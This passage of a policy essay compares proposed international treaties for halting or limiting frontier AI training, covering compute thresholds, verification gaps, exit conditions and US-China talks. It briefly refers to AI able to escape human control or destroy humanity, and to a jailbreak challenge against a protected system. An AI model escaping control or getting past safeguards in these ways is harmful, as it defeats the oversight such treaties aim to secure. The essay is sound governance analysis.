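If somebody found a training method that needed only a tenth of the usual computation, a run of 10²³ operations would produce a model as capable as one that used to need 10²⁴, so the prohibition would start ten times too high. Ordinary progress would have this effect in about two years at the historical rate that MIRI's team cites, a threefold gain each year. A single invention can do it much faster. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, is estimated to have cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. The agreement would ban such research, but somebody might do it secretly or in a country that had not joined.

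The technical body might not notice a new method at first. It could test models from monitored training runs, but those runs could use only approved methods. It would more likely hear about a new one from a whistleblower or an intelligence agency.

Once it knew, its head could cut the limit on training to 10²³ operations the same day and reduce the other computing limits in proportion. The limit on unmonitored clusters would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to one or two. Otherwise, the owner of 16 chips could take about ten weeks to train a model that would previously have taken two years. But MIRI's team expects inspectors to struggle to find clusters of fewer than 100 chips, and the draft gives countries 120 days to locate and declare even the clusters it covers at the start. The head could therefore lower the cluster limit long before anyone could enforce the new one.

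The old limits would return after 30 days unless both the United States and China had approved the new ones. A government whose own researchers had mastered the method might refuse to approve them. The draft doesn't specify whether the head of the technical body could then order the same emergency change again.

A lower limit also would not remove any model already trained with the new method. The agreement mainly controls training, and MIRI's team accepts that controlling how people run a dangerous model would require more invasive inspections. This is one reason the team wants a halt before such models exist.

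### If safety research succeeds

Suppose that after ten years most experts trust a new method for making AI safe, and both governments want more capable models. The emergency power would not normally help, because it applies only when inaction poses a security risk. But the technical body could raise the limit to 10²⁵ operations, and the change would stand if neither government vetoed it. It could also start with exceptions for particular uses, such as medical technology, and allow supervised runs above the general limit.

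Building superintelligence would also require an amendment, because the agreement forbids it outright. The agreement defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Since this definition is based on what a system could do, the ban would cover even a superintelligence that everyone believed was safe. The two governments could amend the text quickly if they agreed.

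If only one of the governments wanted to relax the limits, the limits would stay in place. A government that expected its rival to gain more from new models could veto the change even if it accepted the safety evidence. The evidence would probably also be open to dispute. MIRI's team argues that researchers can learn from failures only while AI is too weak to take over, so they would have one chance to test their methods on a system that could.

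The report that accompanies the draft suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions, including several years of success in alignment research, expert agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored development project. But the legal text contains none of these conditions and would not require the council to vote once they were met.

Some critics say MIRI's proposed halt lacks an exit plan. They would prefer to keep developing AI slowly under international control, building the most capable systems that people could safely contain and using them for safety research. They argue that MIRI's limits would slow the safety work that has to succeed before the halt can end. They also worry that, over several decades, a government might withdraw at a dangerous moment.

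Defenders of the agreement reply that it already creates a body that can relax the rules. They say that later experts will be better able to judge the evidence, and that a more specific plan written today would be guesswork. They add that researchers who needed more computing power for a particular safety experiment could ask that body for permission.

The defenders are right that nobody can write the technical tests now. But a council with the power to relax the rules might never use it. The drafters could require it to vote on relaxation at every three-yearly review and to publish its reasons if it refused. That would create regular pressure to reconsider without fixing the tests in advance.

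### Finke's conditions for relaxing a limit

None of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed set conditions for ending once they had succeeded, so the paper considers what conditions an AI treaty could set for raising a limit on computation in stages. It assumes that NATO's members and China have signed the treaty, that a few less advanced countries have not, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips.

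A good condition would have four properties, in order of importance:

1. It accurately tracks the danger, even if companies or opponents of AI try to manipulate it.
2. It leaves governments enough freedom that they will join and comply.
3. Everyone can verify whether the parties have met it.
4. It has worked in earlier treaties.

Finke grades the candidates as follows:

| Condition | Accuracy | National freedom | Verifiability | Precedent |
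|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leave the condition to be written later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

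The medium grade for accuracy seems too high for a condition based on incidents. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an incident, and a low number of incidents while the limits were in force would not show that AI would be safe without them.

Progress in safety is the only condition Finke grades as highly accurate, but it is hard to turn into a test. In one trial, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Governments that used the first trial as their test would have relaxed a treaty's limits too soon.

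Finke recommends starting with a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the agreement's limits, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to approve these conditions. If they couldn't agree within five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end.

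Under Finke's recommendation, a party could also leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because developers have built a large data centre in about four months, and the signatories would need to respond if an outsider started to catch up. But a signatory that wanted to race could use the same clause. Under the MIRI agreement it would have to spend a year giving up its chips, whereas Finke's recommendation doesn't require this.

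### Duties that depend on a trigger

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would let development continue under supervision. Developers would face strict oversight only if a model's training exceeded a computing threshold. Auditors would then examine the model and the developer's security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

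If safety research succeeded, developers could pass the audits and continue without a change to the treaty. A more efficient algorithm would be harder to deal with, because developers might then be able to train a dangerous model with too little computation to trigger an audit. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set their lowest thresholds anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, and they differ on how often to revise them. If the necessary computation falls by two-thirds each year, a threshold that officials review once a year can become three times too high between reviews. With a review every two months, it would become only about 20% too high.

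The treaty would also need a rule for unclear evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that current tests cannot certify that a system is safe. A pause might never end if developers had to prove safety, and might never begin if the institutes had to prove danger. Scholefield and colleagues report that one researcher wants tests that would clearly persuade policymakers of a danger, while others want developers to provide positive evidence of safety.

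### Halts that never end and halts that end too soon

The four proposals would protect the parties against different mistakes.

| Proposal | Danger that nobody can lift the halt | Danger that it ends too easily |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | High, because either leading country can preserve the limits | Low on paper, but high if either leading country leaves and keeps its chips |
| Book draft | Lower for the computing limits, but high for the ban itself, because any party can block an amendment | Moderate, because a majority could raise the limits too early |
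| Finke's recommendation | Low at first, then dependent on the conditions the parties accept | High, because the limits end if the parties can't agree |
| Conditional treaty | Low if the institutes must prove danger, high if developers must prove safety | High, because a dangerous model may not trigger an audit |

The most important provision is whether the halt ends or continues when governments disagree. Suppose there is a 40% chance that people will know how to build advanced AI safely after five years, and that governments are equally likely to deadlock either way. Ending the halt by default is then better only if continuing an unnecessary halt would do more than one and a half times as much harm as ending a necessary one. Finke assumes the signatories consider AI about as dangerous as nuclear war seemed in the 1960s. Governments that believed this should want the limits to continue during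 a deadlock.

The better argument for an expiry date is that more governments might sign. Suppose a lasting halt is worth 1 unit and one that lapses is worth nothing. If an expiry date raised the chance of an agreement from 5% to 20%, but gave the halt a 50% chance of lapsing, the expected value would still rise from 0.05 to 0.10.

If negotiators could get an agreement without an expiry date, they might combine the two approaches. Finke's new organisation could propose conditions within five years, while MIRI's limits would stay in force until the parties met those conditions or jointly decided to end the halt. Neither government could end the halt by refusing to negotiate. But either could prolong it by rejecting every proposed condition, so the parties might need an outside panel to settle disputes over the conditions.

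### Where the US-China talks stand

The talks between the United States and China are still far from any of these agreements. According to the Greek news site InfoCom, when the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel in September, it did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent expected a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi to advance the two countries' AI dialogue. The meeting was planned around a summit on 18 and 19 November, and the dialogue is meant to include an exchange of model-testing methods. None of the steps announced before the meeting would limit which AI models either country could train.

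The two countries have barely started on the steps in MIRI's plan. MIRI proposes that they first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and begin tracking chips at home. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs, before negotiating limits that inspectors could verify. The incident channel would provide part of that communication, but officials still have to make it work.

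In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they report it to each other. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that US-China relations currently allow.

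Neither country would have to give up any chips to take part in the channel or the exchange of testing methods, and either could withdraw later. If these measures worked, the two governments would have some shared evidence about dangerous models and some experience of agreeing on a trigger. The governments would need both before they could decide together when to tighten or relax a limit on training.
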